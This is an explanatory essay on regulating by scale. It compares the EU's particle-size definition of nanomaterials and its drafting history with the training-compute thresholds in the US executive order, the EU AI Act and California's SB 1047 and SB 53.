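# Regulating by scale: what nanomaterial size limits suggest about AI compute thresholds

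## What does it mean to regulate by scale instead of by product?

A scale threshold is a legal cutoff in a measured quantity, such as particle size or the amount of computation used to train an AI model, that determines what a rule covers. European law uses particle size to identify nanomaterials, which consist largely of particles between 1 and 100 billionths of a metre across. Since 2023, several governments have used the number of arithmetic operations performed in training to identify the AI models they most want to watch. The size threshold dates from 2011, and the European Commission took most of a decade to review it before revising it. The compute thresholds are too new to have a similar history, which is the main reason to look at the older case.

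Most safety law starts from a product and how people use it. A company that wants to sell a medicine has to show a medicines agency that the drug works and is safe enough for a particular group of patients. Pesticide regulators consider crops, farm workers and residues. Toy regulators assume that children will put toys in their mouths. In each case, the regulator knows roughly who will come into contact with the product, and how, before anyone measures anything.

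Nanomaterials are hard to regulate by product because no single use or industry connects them. The European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022), a staff document, lists food packaging, drug delivery, water clean-up and batteries among their uses. It also counts welding fumes, which are produced unintentionally, as nanomaterials. Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues point out in *25 years of research and regulation* (2025) that particle size is the only feature all nanomaterials share.

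General-purpose AI models are, if anything, harder to sort by product. The same model may draft a lease for one customer and debug billing software for the next. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the state's law on the most advanced models, describes a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A rule for legal or medical software would apply to such a model only occasionally.

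Whether lawmakers should regulate AI models or only their uses is disputed, and Ball (2025) and a co-author, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, treat the question as central to AI policy. People who favour rules on uses argue that these let developers experiment without needing licences or having to meet many complicated technical standards. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) worry instead that, because people can use one model for so many purposes, a rule aimed at the model may miss the place where the risk arises. In practice Europe does both. Its AI Act has separate chapters on prohibited and high-risk uses, and its nanomaterial definition applies within older laws on chemicals, biocides and medical devices. The scale threshold supplements product law for things that don't fit well into product categories.

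### What changes when particles get very small

A solid cube one centimetre on a side has a surface area of six square centimetres. If it is cut into cubes 100 nanometres (nm) on a side, a nanometre being one billionth of a metre, the result is a thousand trillion cubes with the same total weight. Their combined surface area is 60 square metres, about the floor area of a small flat. With 10 nm cubes, it is 600 square metres. A cube of side *d* has a surface-to-volume ratio of 6/*d*, so cutting the same material into cubes with one-tenth the side length gives ten times the surface area.

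A solid reacts with its surroundings at its surface, so a gram of very fine powder usually reacts or dissolves faster than a gram of coarse powder. The European Commission's 2011 definition of a nanomaterial included surface area as an alternative test, with a threshold of 60 square metres per cubic centimetre.

At the smallest sizes, a few nanometres, quantum effects also matter. An electron in a large crystal can have an almost continuous range of energies. In a crystal only a few nanometres wide, the electron is confined, and its possible energies separate into steps that grow wider as the crystal shrinks. As a result, crystals of the semiconductor cadmium selenide glow blue under ultraviolet light when they are about 2 nm across and red when they are about 6 nm across.

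Materials don't change abruptly at 100 nm. Surface area relative to volume rises smoothly as particles shrink past that size, and quantum effects mostly appear well below it. Rasmussen and colleagues place the "truly nano-related effects" at the lower end of the range and say they vary with the material's chemistry. The upper cut-off is sharp because companies and regulators need certainty.

Manufacturers want the changed properties, such as strength, reactivity and conductivity. Regulators worry that the same changes may alter how a material behaves in a body or a river. Some nanoparticles can also travel where larger particles cannot, for instance from the lungs into the bloodstream. So the working assumption is that risk rises as particles shrink, though toxicity tests support this for only some materials.

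### What training compute counts

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. To train a language model, a developer's computers run enormous amounts of text through it and have it predict each next piece. They compare each prediction with the actual text, then adjust the parameters slightly to make the next prediction a little better. Each round takes arithmetic, nearly all of it multiplication and addition. A single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

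Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole training process. It differs from a chip's speed, measured in operations per second, as an odometer reading differs from a speedometer reading. People often confuse the two because their abbreviations look alike. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip common in AI training a few years ago, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Running one at that speed for a week takes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. By the same arithmetic, a developer would need about 53,000 A100s to reach 10^25 FLOP in a week, all running at full rated speed, which chips seldom reach in practice.

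Using more operations in training tends to produce a better model because a developer can use them to add parameters, which let the model capture finer patterns, or to train on more data, which gives it more patterns to find. Researchers have found that a model's average prediction error, known as its loss, falls in a regular way as training compute grows. These regularities are called scaling laws. Models with lower loss also tend to perform better at actual tasks.

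The link between compute and capability is only a tendency. Heim and Koessler note that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, at least for a while, and that some abilities seem to appear suddenly even as the loss falls smoothly. The link also changes over time. As methods improve, the same number of operations produces more capability each year, a trend known as rising algorithmic efficiency.

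Two arguments link capability to risk. The first is that a model that is good at finding software flaws can help criminals as well as security teams. The second is that people use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more, so its failures do more harm. These arguments underlie the assumption that risk rises as training runs grow.

### The lines themselves

The table lists the current thresholds. The nanomaterial entry follows the summary of the 2022 definition in the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Nanomaterials*, but omits the special provision for very thin fibres and flakes. The European AI entry comes from *Article 51*, the European Commission's online text of that part of the AI Act.

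| Rule | Quantity | Line | Risk thought to rise as |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU definition of nanomaterial (2022) | Size of solid particles | 50 percent or more of the particles, by number, have at least one external dimension of 1 to 100 nm | particles shrink |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | training runs grow |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | training runs grow |

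The number 10^25 is ten trillion trillion, and California's threshold is ten times that. The 50 percent in the European definition refers to the number of particles, not their weight. It is a second threshold, in addition to the size limit, and is needed because a powder always contains particles of different sizes. AI law doesn't need a second threshold because each training run has a single compute total.

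### Proxies and the two ways they miss

No instrument directly measures how dangerous a powder or an AI model is. Lawmakers therefore regulate a proxy, a quantity they can measure and hope correlates with danger.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer thought all rules were somewhat like this. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes a rule as a generalization with a justification behind it. The justification for a minimum driving age is that only responsible people should drive, and the rule sets the age at sixteen because officials can check a birth date but not responsibility. Speed limits work the same way. A police officer enforcing a limit of 55 miles per hour has to find out how fast a car was going. She has no power to decide what speed is unlawful or which speeding drivers deserve to be let off. If she were told instead to "ensure safe driving", she would have to judge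 every car on its merits.

Making the job simpler introduces two kinds of error. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers something that does not pose the risk, such as a skilled driver breaking the speed limit by doing 60 on an empty road on a clear morning. It is under-inclusive when it misses something that does pose the risk, such as someone doing a legal 50 in freezing fog. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, borrows Schauer's example and concludes that a rule people can easily follow and enforce is often worth the errors.

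Both kinds of error can occur with nanomaterials and AI. The European definition covers a powder of harmless 80 nm grains but not a toxic powder of 150 nm grains. A developer can use 10^26 operations on a mediocre model, while a much smaller model turns out to be dangerously good at one thing. California's legislators anticipated the second possibility, writing in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

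On Schauer's account, a limit counts as a rule only if officials apply it even where it gives the wrong result. If they waive it whenever it seems silly, it becomes a rule of thumb, and nobody can plan around it. An AI company deciding on a training run, or a chemical company choosing a grinding process, wants to know beforehand which side of the line it will land on. Schauer's account also allows a rule to serve its purpose without its exact number being right. The Institute for Law & AI remarks in a separate commentary that there is something inherently arbitrary about a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66. Showing that 100 nm or 10^25 FLOP is arbitrary is therefore a weak objection, and a stronger one would be that particle size or training compute no longer tracks the risk.

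That danger is greater for training compute and particle size than for speed on the road. Speed affects harm fairly directly, since a faster car hits harder. Training compute is linked to harm through several steps. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" because none of these correlations is perfect. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that definitions with proxies nested inside proxies are especially prone to drift from their purpose. Particle size is also linked to risk indirectly. It may change a material's properties, which may in turn change how toxic the material is or where it travels, and only then does the risk to anyone change. The Commission's staff document qualifies nearly every one of these steps with "may"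 or "possibly".

### A filter or a verdict

A driver who exceeds a speed limit of 55 has broken the law, however safely they were driving. Police could instead use the same number as a filter, with a camera flagging every car above 55 and an officer then checking the footage to see whether anyone was in danger.

Both the nanomaterial line and the compute lines are, at least on paper, filters. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) bases the definition on particle size "irrespective" of hazard or risk. The staff document explains that the special provisions for nanomaterials exist to make sure each material is properly assessed, so a definition that presumed the result of that assessment would defeat their purpose. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne a year of a substance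 in nanoform has to supply extra information about it. A material outside the definition may still need testing, and the European Food Safety Authority has guidance on when a conventional food ingredient contains enough nanoparticles to be tested at the nanoscale.

Heim and Koessler argue for the same division of labour in AI. Compute should be an "initial filter", since it is easy to check and available before training starts. Tests of what the model can do should then determine which precautions it needs. They point to other laws that work this way. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a full ecological risk assessment. The AI Act broadly follows the pattern. Above 10^25 FLOP, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.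 Under the Act's recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the number is an initial threshold that regulators are expected to supplement with benchmarks.

The distinction affects how much error regulators can tolerate in a proxy. If crossing a threshold meant a ban, every false alarm would keep a harmless product off the market. If it means paperwork and some tests, regulators can tolerate many false alarms. Misses are a more serious problem for a filter, because whatever it lets through may get no further review. Heim and Koessler conclude that the cruder the proxy, the lighter the duties it should trigger.

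A company whose model crosses the EU AI Act's compute threshold must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. For a small developer, that is much more than a closer look. The Act calls such a model a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which a reader without the background could understandably take as a finding that the model is dangerous.

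## How did nanomaterials come to be defined by size?

In 2008 the European Commission reviewed EU law and concluded that it already covered the risks of nanomaterials in principle, although no EU law mentioned them by name. In April 2009 the European Parliament called for a comprehensive, science-based definition. The Commission provided one in its *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011).

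Scientists already had loose definitions of nanomaterials. Greßler and Gazsó (2013), in *Definition of the term “nanomaterial”*, quote one from the Commission's own advisers, the Scientific Committee on Emerging and Newly Identified Health Risks (SCENIHR). It covers a material made of separate parts if many of them are, in at least one direction, "of the order of 100 nm or less". That is precise enough for a chemist, but a company can't use it to work out whether it owes a regulator extra safety data, because neither "many" nor "of the order of" has a set limit. By October 2011 the Commission had replaced both phrases with numbers.

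### Two reports and a draft

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published *Considerations on a Definition of Nanomaterial for Regulatory Purposes* in mid-2010. In it, Lövestam, Rauscher and colleagues advised the Commission to cover materials made of particles, to choose wording that would work across EU law, and to stay in line with other countries. They wanted size to be the only defining property, so they called for clear limits for the nanoscale.

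SCENIHR published a draft opinion that July and adopted the final version in December. The committee agreed that size was the right thing to measure but had reservations about a single cutoff, because 100 nm was used by consensus and no scientific evidence supported it. It proposed sorting materials in steps instead, as CosmeticsDesign's *European scientific body advises on nanomaterial definition* (2010) describes. If a material's median particle size is below 100 nm, assessors should assume it needs a nano-specific risk assessment. If the median is between 100 and 500 nm, some particles are probably below 100 nm, and assessors use a percentage threshold to decide whether there are enough of them to matter. If the median is above 500 nm, nano-specific assessment has low priority.

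The percentage was 0.15, a figure that comes from the bell curve, where roughly 0.15 percent of values lie more than three standard deviations below the average. The committee was in effect asking whether 100 nm fell inside the ordinary spread of a material's particle sizes. If a powder's grain sizes follow a bell curve with an average of 240 nm and a standard deviation of 50 nm, about 0.26 percent of the grains are smaller than 100 nm. The powder therefore counts as a nanomaterial, although a typical grain is more than twice the limit.

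The Commission didn't wait for the final opinion. On 21 October 2010 it put out its own draft, which Bergeson (2010), in *EC Begins Consultation on Recommendation on Definition of the Term Nanomaterial*, summarised for industry lawyers. A material would qualify if it met any one of three tests:

- more than 1 percent of its particles, by number, had an external dimension between 1 and 100 nm;
- it had internal or surface structures in that range;
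- its surface area exceeded 60 square metres per cubic centimetre.

This was a very wide net. The second test alone could have caught a computer chip.

### Who pushed which way

The Nanotechnology Industries Association, a trade body, had already opposed SCENIHR's 0.15 percent threshold on scientific, technical and economic grounds. It also disputed the committee's view that there was no scientific basis for choosing an upper size limit. The association argued that nano-specific effects, meaning changes in a material's basic physical and chemical properties, appear below 30 nm, and that a definition should describe those effects.

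Consumer groups, by contrast, wanted the definition to cover larger materials. ANEC/BEUC (2010), a joint reply from two European consumer organisations, welcomed the Commission's draft but called 100 nm too restrictive. Their best evidence was a 2008 experiment in which researchers put carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and saw asbestos-like damage. One of the two harmful samples had a diameter of 165 nm, so a 100 nm limit would have excluded it. The groups noted that two Swiss federal offices recommended 500 nm, and they asked the Commission to consider functional properties as well as size. They also called the exercise "rather a political than a scientific definition", and meant this as a reason to revise the definition when better evidence arrived.

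The industry association and the consumer groups both wanted the definition to include properties. The association wanted this because it expected a test based on properties to shrink the category, while the consumer groups wanted it because they expected the category to grow.

In 2010, the German and international chemical industry associations both proposed weighing the particles instead of counting them, so that a material would qualify if at least 10 percent of its mass was nanoscale. This test is usually far more lenient than a limit of 50 percent by number, despite the lower percentage, because a particle's weight rises with the cube of its width. Suppose 99 of every 100 grains in a powder are 50 nm across and the other is 1,000 nm across. The large grain weighs as much as 8,000 of the small ones, so the powder is 99 percent nanoscale by number but only about 1.2 percent by weight,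 and it would not have counted as a nanomaterial under the industry rule. SCENIHR had argued for counting particles for this reason, and the Commission sided with the committee.

The table shows how far apart the proposals were. Most of the figures come from the European Commission's 2022 staff review.

| Proposal | Share of material that must be nanoscale | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| SCENIHR (2010) | 0.15 percent | number |
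| Commission draft (October 2010) | more than 1 percent | number |
| Chemical industry associations (2010) | 10 percent | mass |
| Commission recommendation (2011) | 50 percent | number |
| Swiss guideline on safety data sheets (2012) | 1 percent | number |
| European trade unions (2014) | 80 percent, with 10 to 80 percent counting as a mixture | number |

The trade unions' 80 percent threshold is surprisingly high, given that they wanted wide coverage. They reserved the name for clear cases and used a lower threshold to decide what the regulator should examine. Under their scheme, a powder with 30 percent nanoscale particles was a mixture of a nanoform and an ordinary substance, so it still came to the regulator's attention.

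### The text, clause by clause

The Commission adopted its recommendation on 18 October 2011. Agence Europe's *Commission proposes common definition of nanomaterial* quoted Janez Potočnik, the environment commissioner, as saying that industry needed "a clear coherent regulatory framework". The Commission explained its choices in a Q&A that EUbusiness reprinted as *Commission Recommendation on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011).

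The Commission's definition covered natural, incidental and manufactured materials, while most other proposed definitions covered only engineered ones. The Commission reasoned that the definition should not depend on people's intentions because a particle's properties don't. "Engineered" is also ambiguous, since a factory may know that its process gives off nanoscale dust as a by-product without intending to make any. The Commission expected individual laws to narrow the scope again, since a law on manufactured chemicals would apply only to manufactured nanomaterials.

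Small particles tend to stick together. The recommendation distinguishes agglomerates, in which the particles are weakly bonded, from aggregates, in which they are strongly bonded or fused. Both are measured by the size of their constituent particles, so a clump 2,000 nm across counts as a nanomaterial if it consists of 40 nm grains. The Commission chose this rule because clusters can break up later and because clustered particles may behave just as loose ones do. Titanium dioxide nanoparticles, for instance, still absorb ultraviolet light after they have fused.

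The Commission dropped the October draft's test for internal and surface structure. Many ordinary solids have some structure at the nanoscale, and the Commission said it lacked the evidence to decide which to include. Without that test, computer chips fell outside the definition. Proteins and the tiny fat structures in mayonnaise also fell outside it, because they are not particles in the Commission's sense.

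The Commission's size criterion is one or more external dimensions from 1 to 100 nm, so a flake 50 nm thick qualifies however wide it is, and a fibre 50 nm across qualifies however long it is. The International Organization for Standardization had defined the nanoscale as "approximately" 1 to 100 nm. The Commission dropped "approximately" as unsuitable for law but kept the range, conceding that it had no clear scientific justification for either end. Specific effects can occur outside the range, and particles inside it may show none. The Commission followed common practice "in the absence of better arguments for other thresholds". *Regulation of nanomaterials needs more than definition alone*, from the Dutch public health institute RIVM, likewise describes the limit as a pragmatic choice without a solid scientific basis.

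**Fifty percent or more of the particles, by number.** In practice this asks whether the median particle is 100 nm or smaller.

Lawmakers could replace the 50 percent threshold with any figure from 1 to 50 percent where concerns for the environment, health, safety or competitiveness warranted it. France copied this option into the decree for its national register of nanomaterials. No EU law ever used it, partly because setting each new figure would have required a separate process. The Commission deleted the option in 2022.

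The Commission added fullerenes, graphene and single-wall carbon nanotubes to the definition by name because all three are textbook nanomaterials but can fall below the lower limit of 1 nm. Fullerenes are closed cages of carbon atoms, and the best-known is about 0.7 nm across. Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and a single-wall carbon nanotube is such a sheet rolled into a tube. Naming fullerenes made the definition inconsistent on a strict reading. A fullerene is a single molecule, and single molecules were not particles according to the questions and answers. Fullerenes wider than 1 nm therefore did not count as nanomaterials, although the smallest ones did because they were named.

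**Surface area as a shortcut.** A material also counted as a nanomaterial if it had more than 60 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre, the figure for 100 nm cubes. But a low surface area did not exclude a material that met the definition by particle count.

The document was a recommendation, so it was not binding until a law adopted it. The Commission had defined small and medium-sized enterprises the same way and was pleased with the result. It also wrote that laws might need to exclude some materials that met the definition, or include others smaller than 1 nm or larger than 100 nm. It promised to review the definition by December 2014, and in particular whether to raise or lower the 50 percent threshold.

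### Why 50 percent

The Commission explained the percentage in recital 11, one of the numbered reasons that precede the operative text. It admitted that there was "no unequivocal scientific basis" for any specific value. It had been advised to use 0.15 percent but rejected that figure because so many materials would have met it. According to the questions and answers, most solid materials contain some nanoparticles and certain powders contain a lot, so a threshold of 0.15 percent could have covered too many materials for regulators to tailor their rules sensibly.

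That is a decent argument against 0.15 percent, but it doesn't justify 50 percent. A threshold of 5 or 10 percent would also have excluded most solids with a trace of fine dust, and the Commission published no estimate of how many materials each threshold would capture. Its own draft had set the threshold at 1 percent a year earlier. The Commission said it chose 50 percent to try to separate materials that may have novel properties from conventional chemicals, but that is the aim of the whole definition and would fit almost any number. It didn't state plainly until its 2022 review that 50 percent was a convention, in line with the habit of naming a thing after what it mostly consists of.

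The majority rule is a reasonable way to name materials. But the definition was also meant to pick out materials for closer examination, and the rule is much harder to defend for that purpose, because missing a hazardous material is worse than examining a harmless one. The Commission partly accepted this. In Recital 11 it acknowledged that even a small number of nanoscale particles "may in certain cases justify a targeted assessment", but added that it would be misleading to call such materials nanomaterials. These two statements are compatible, and the trade unions' two-tier scheme would have reflected both. The Commission instead used one threshold for both naming and screening, and left the option of a lower percentage for cases where the two should differ.

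The final percentage moved a long way toward industry's position, and companies shared the Commission's stated worry about catching too many materials. But industry lost on other points. The Commission counted particles instead of weighing them, kept the 100 nm limit although the trade association saw effects only below 30 nm, and covered clusters, as the consumer groups had asked. The published reasons show that the Commission made a choice about the workload of regulators and firms, but not who persuaded it.

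### Maynard, Stamm and the case for no definition

In July 2011, three months before the Commission settled its definition, Andrew Maynard argued against having one in a *Nature* article titled "Don't Define Nanomaterials". Maynard, a leading scholar of nanotechnology risk, had earlier supported a regulatory definition.

Maynard feared that policymakers were pushing the science aside because they wanted a clear definition. He wrote that risk depends on particle shape, porosity, surface area and chemistry as well as size. Some of these factors matter more as particles shrink, but not always. Materials sometimes switch from conventional to unconventional behaviour, but the point where this happens depends on the material and on where people use it, so no single cutoff can be right for all of them. Dana (2013), in *The Case for an Information-Forcing Regulatory Definition of “Nanomaterials”*,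 quotes Maynard's conclusion that a one-size-fits-all definition "will fail to capture what is important for addressing risk". Maynard wanted regulators to act on triggers tied to how a material behaves, and to judge each material in its context.

Hermann Stamm of the Joint Research Centre, who had co-written its 2010 report, replied in *Nature* that law needs a workable cutoff. The Commission's questions and answers, published that October, give more detailed reasons. EU rules on labelling or notification apply directly to every producer, so each producer must be able to tell whether it is covered. A definition based on properties would make this hard, because properties vary between nanomaterials and it is often unclear whether a given property comes from a particle's size, its chemistry or both. Such a definition also risks being circular, because it is supposed to tell a company which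 materials to test, but the company often can't know a material's properties until it has tested it.

Gold is a useful test of the two positions. Zócalo Public Square's *Why We Need to Define "Nanomaterial"*, an essay broadly on Maynard's side, notes that gold particles smaller than 3 nm strongly speed up certain chemical reactions, while larger ones are inert. The Commission's definition treats a 3 nm gold powder and a 90 nm gold powder alike. A trigger tied to catalytic activity would separate them, and here Maynard is clearly right about the science. But chemists can write that trigger only because they have studied gold. If a regulator waits for evidence of unusual behaviour, it has no grounds for asking anyone to look for such behaviour in a powder that nobody has studied.

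The nanotubes in the mouse experiment are a problem for both men's positions. At 165 nm, they fell outside the size range. A behavioural trigger would have covered them, but only after researchers had done the experiment, which no rule of either kind required.

Stamm's side also had a weakness. A size limit is "workable" only if people can tell which side of it a material falls on. In its questions and answers, the Commission called size relatively straightforward to measure compared with other properties. But in recital 6 of the recommendation, it wrote that measuring particle sizes "is challenging in many cases" and that different methods may give results that don't match. The Zócalo essay goes further and describes the measurement as infeasible for many materials at the time. The Commission was relying partly on the hope that laboratories would become able to make these measurements.

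Stamm's case for a workable line justifies having a number but not any particular number, since a cutoff of 60 nm or 300 nm would have been just as clear to a manufacturer. According to the recitals, the numbers chosen came from custom and convenience.

Still, the Commission had the stronger argument on whether EU law needed a definition. Maynard's approach suits a regulator that examines every product before sale, because it doesn't need a rule for choosing where to start. The Zócalo essay ends by recommending a similar system, in which all new materials are screened for safety whatever their size. Without such a system, someone has to decide which few of the many thousands of powders on the market to examine first, and size at least lets them decide before test results are available. Maynard's warning applies later, when officials or companies begin to treat everything outside the definition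 as safe. The Commission had written that the definition implied nothing about hazard, but it could not make people read it that way.

### What companies have reason to find out

David Dana, a law professor at Northwestern University, answered Maynard differently. He accepted that any definition would cover many harmless materials but did not think this mattered much, because an agency could define 10,000 materials as nanomaterials, pick 1,000 for testing, and put warning labels on only a handful. Maynard seemed to fear that the name itself would taint all 10,000. Dana thought people would worry less about nanotechnology if they could see regulators examining it closely, and he doubted they would believe an agency was doing so if it couldn't say what it was examining.

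Dana was mainly interested in what a definition leads companies to learn and reveal. A manufacturer already knows some facts about its material, such as particle size and chemical identity, or can find them out cheaply. Other facts are expensive to learn, especially how the material behaves in a body or a river. Dana argued that companies have reasons to withhold what they know and to avoid learning more, and wrote that ignorance is "sometimes and perhaps many times rational". Disclosure can bring expensive new requirements or a ban. Research raises a firm's costs above those of competitors that don't do it, and a firm that discovers a danger may face lawsuits and heavier penalties for having known about it.

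From this he argued against definitions based on novel properties. If the law covers only materials with novel properties, a company can say it didn't realise its material had any, and the less it has tested, the more believable that is. A definition based on size leaves less room for this excuse. His argument has little to do with scientific accuracy.

Dana argued that a size test also has a weakness, because it obliges companies to hand over what they already know but gives them no reason to pay for toxicity studies. He therefore proposed that a material inside the size range could leave the category if its maker showed both that its size would cause no harm in the way people would use it and that it had no novel properties that could hurt people or the environment. Companies would then have a motive to do the research, because good results would free them from regulation.

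The evidence for this picture is weaker than the logic. Dana's main example is a voluntary American reporting programme that yielded little data. It shows that firms are reluctant to share information, which is not quite the same as being reluctant to seek it. His route out of the category also has an obvious risk, because the company that wants to leave would run or pay for the tests. Regulators would need the staff and expertise to check them. Dana recognised that outsiders might not be able to help, and complained that companies marked far too much of what they gave the US Environmental Protection Agency as confidential.

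The 2011 recommendation has the first half of Dana's design, an objective trigger, but not the second. A company can change its material's status by changing the particle count, but not by learning more about the material's safety. A manufacturer whose powder is 52 percent nanoscale therefore has a reason to adjust the grinding until it reaches 48 percent, and the Zócalo essay predicted that companies would do this. Individual laws could still supply an exit of the kind Dana wanted, since the Commission had left them free to exclude materials.

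His distinction applies fairly well to AI. A developer can calculate how many operations a training run will take from plans it has to make anyway, much as a manufacturer can find out the size of its grains. Learning whether the finished model could help someone carry out a cyberattack takes deliberate and sometimes expensive testing, and the developer may not welcome the result.

Dana also worried that definitions would become outdated. Regulators are overworked and tend to leave things as they are, so he wanted each agency to commit to reviewing its definition at least every five years and publicly explaining why it had or hadn't changed it. He wanted citizens and companies to be able to petition at any time to add or remove a material. The Commission had set itself a tighter deadline, December 2014, and had named the 50 percent figure as the main thing to reconsider. It finished the review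 in June 2022 and kept the figure.

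## How did AI laws come to be triggered by training compute?

The United States set the first compute threshold on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI. This was sixteen months after the European Commission finished reviewing its nanomaterial definition. The order's reporting rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

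A developer above either threshold had to tell the government about current or planned training and how it protected the model's weights, the learned parameters that a thief could use to run a copy. It also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. The order didn't require companies to run those tests or secure the weights, but Heim and Koessler thought the reporting duty would push them to do both, since companies wouldn't want to look irresponsible to the government.

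Biden's order contains no explanation of either number. Both were interim figures, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined replacements. The best clue to the choice of 10^26 is how it compared with the training compute of existing models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* puts it at roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. That implies GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and 10^26 is the next power of ten. The paper also cites proposals to set the threshold above any model already deployed. As late as July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model that a developer had officially reported as exceeding 10^26.

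The biological threshold is harder to explain. A lower threshold made some sense because specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. But Heim and Koessler doubted that compute was the right measure for these tools at all, because researchers had barely studied scaling laws in biology and many laboratories could afford training runs of that size. One model had probably crossed the threshold by mid-2024. Pistillo and colleagues add that an outsider would struggle to check how much of a model's training data was biological.

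President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to put the reporting duties into practice, but had not finalized it.

### Europe's presumption

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024 with a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the American one. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate and secure the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

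Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model's specifications don't show whether it meets this definition, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations does. The company can then try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. David Dana had wanted a similar option for nanomaterials.

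Unlike the American threshold, Europe's applied to models already in use. By July 2024, one model available in the EU had officially crossed it, Inflection-2, from the American start-up Inflection. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 over it. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a briefing from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, reports that the Commission justified the figure by saying the capabilities of models above it were "not yet well enough understood" and could pose systemic risks. That is a reason to look at those models closely, but it isn't evidence that danger begins at 10^25, and the Commission didn't present it as such.

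### What a run of that size costs

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of training runs of 10^25 and 10^26 operations in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024). Clark assumed that a developer rented Nvidia H100 chips for $2 an hour each and ran them at 40 percent of their top speed, which is about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. At that rate, one chip performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs about $69 million. Clark added 50 percent for bugs and breakdowns, for a total of $104 million. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^25 operations costs $10.4 million.

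These figures cover only the rent on chips for one training run. They leave out salaries and earlier experiments, which can easily cost more than the run itself. A run of GPT-4's size costs about $21 million by Clark's method, but Pistillo and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop.

Even so, by this estimate the two thresholds cover very different numbers of companies. By early 2024, very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent $10 million. Clark guessed that the French start-up Mistral was one of the latter. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had expected when drafting the law.

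### California tries twice

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which used the American figure of 10^26 operations and added a cost test. A model was covered only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began, according to the copy of the bill in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, or trained it further on extra data, took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

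The cost test was meant to protect smaller developers. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and the test would have exempted those whose runs cost less than $100 million. But it would also have raised the amount of computation needed to trigger the law. At Clark's basic price of $69 million for 10^26 operations, a developer would have had to use about 1.4 × 10^26 before the law applied. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so this threshold would have kept rising. Meanwhile, better methods were making smaller runs more capable, which was a reason to lower it.

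SB 1047 attached much heavier duties to its compute threshold than Biden's executive order had. Before training began, a developer would have needed strong cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year.

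The release ban depended on a judgement about the model's risk, so for that purpose the compute threshold was still a filter. The shutdown and protocol duties depended only on the model's training compute and cost.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His veto message objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

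A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which keeps the compute threshold but drops the cost test and the release ban. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must meet additional requirements.

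Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. A large developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

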